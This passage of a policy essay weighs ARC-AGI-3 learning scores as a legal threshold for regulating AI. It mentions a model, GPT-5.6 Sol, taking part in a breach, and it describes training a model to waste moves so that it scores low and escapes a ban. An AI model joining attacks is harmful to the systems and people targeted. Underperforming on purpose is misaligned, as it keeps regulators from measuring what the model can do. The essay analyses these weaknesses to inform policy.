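Learning ability is a much worse guide to misuse. A system that learns nothing after its release could still be dangerous if it already contained working attacks on thousands of known software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach in the same month that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even with better memory settings, it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so a ban set at human learning efficiency would not have covered it.

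Defenders can sometimes adapt to a system that can't adapt to them, as Go players did when they learned to beat KataGo. But adapting takes time, and it helps little if the first attack does the damage. A learning threshold would therefore need a separate test for dangerous abilities.

Scores would also be hard to use as a legal threshold. Under a law banning systems that scored 90% or more on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been illegal with the adapter and legal with the Standard harness. Regulators could require testing with the best memory arrangement available, since anyone using the model for harm would choose it too. But a developer could still train a model to waste moves. Because the formula squares the ratio, a model that learned as efficiently as the human player but made one useless move for every useful one would score 25%.

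Legislators could set a lower threshold as a warning, but it might not give them much time. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to pass 10%, in late July, and Astra reached 99.9% about six weeks later.

As with a published task list, a developer facing prosecution would want a low score, so it would avoid training its model on similar games. The law could still catch harmless systems, because a developer might train a model on games for other reasons, and with enough practice the model could score highly without being good at learning anything else.

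New kinds of test would reduce this problem, but they are expensive to make. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio, produced 135 games and tested about 500 people. Less than six months after the release, a model scored 99.9%. The foundation is now considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.
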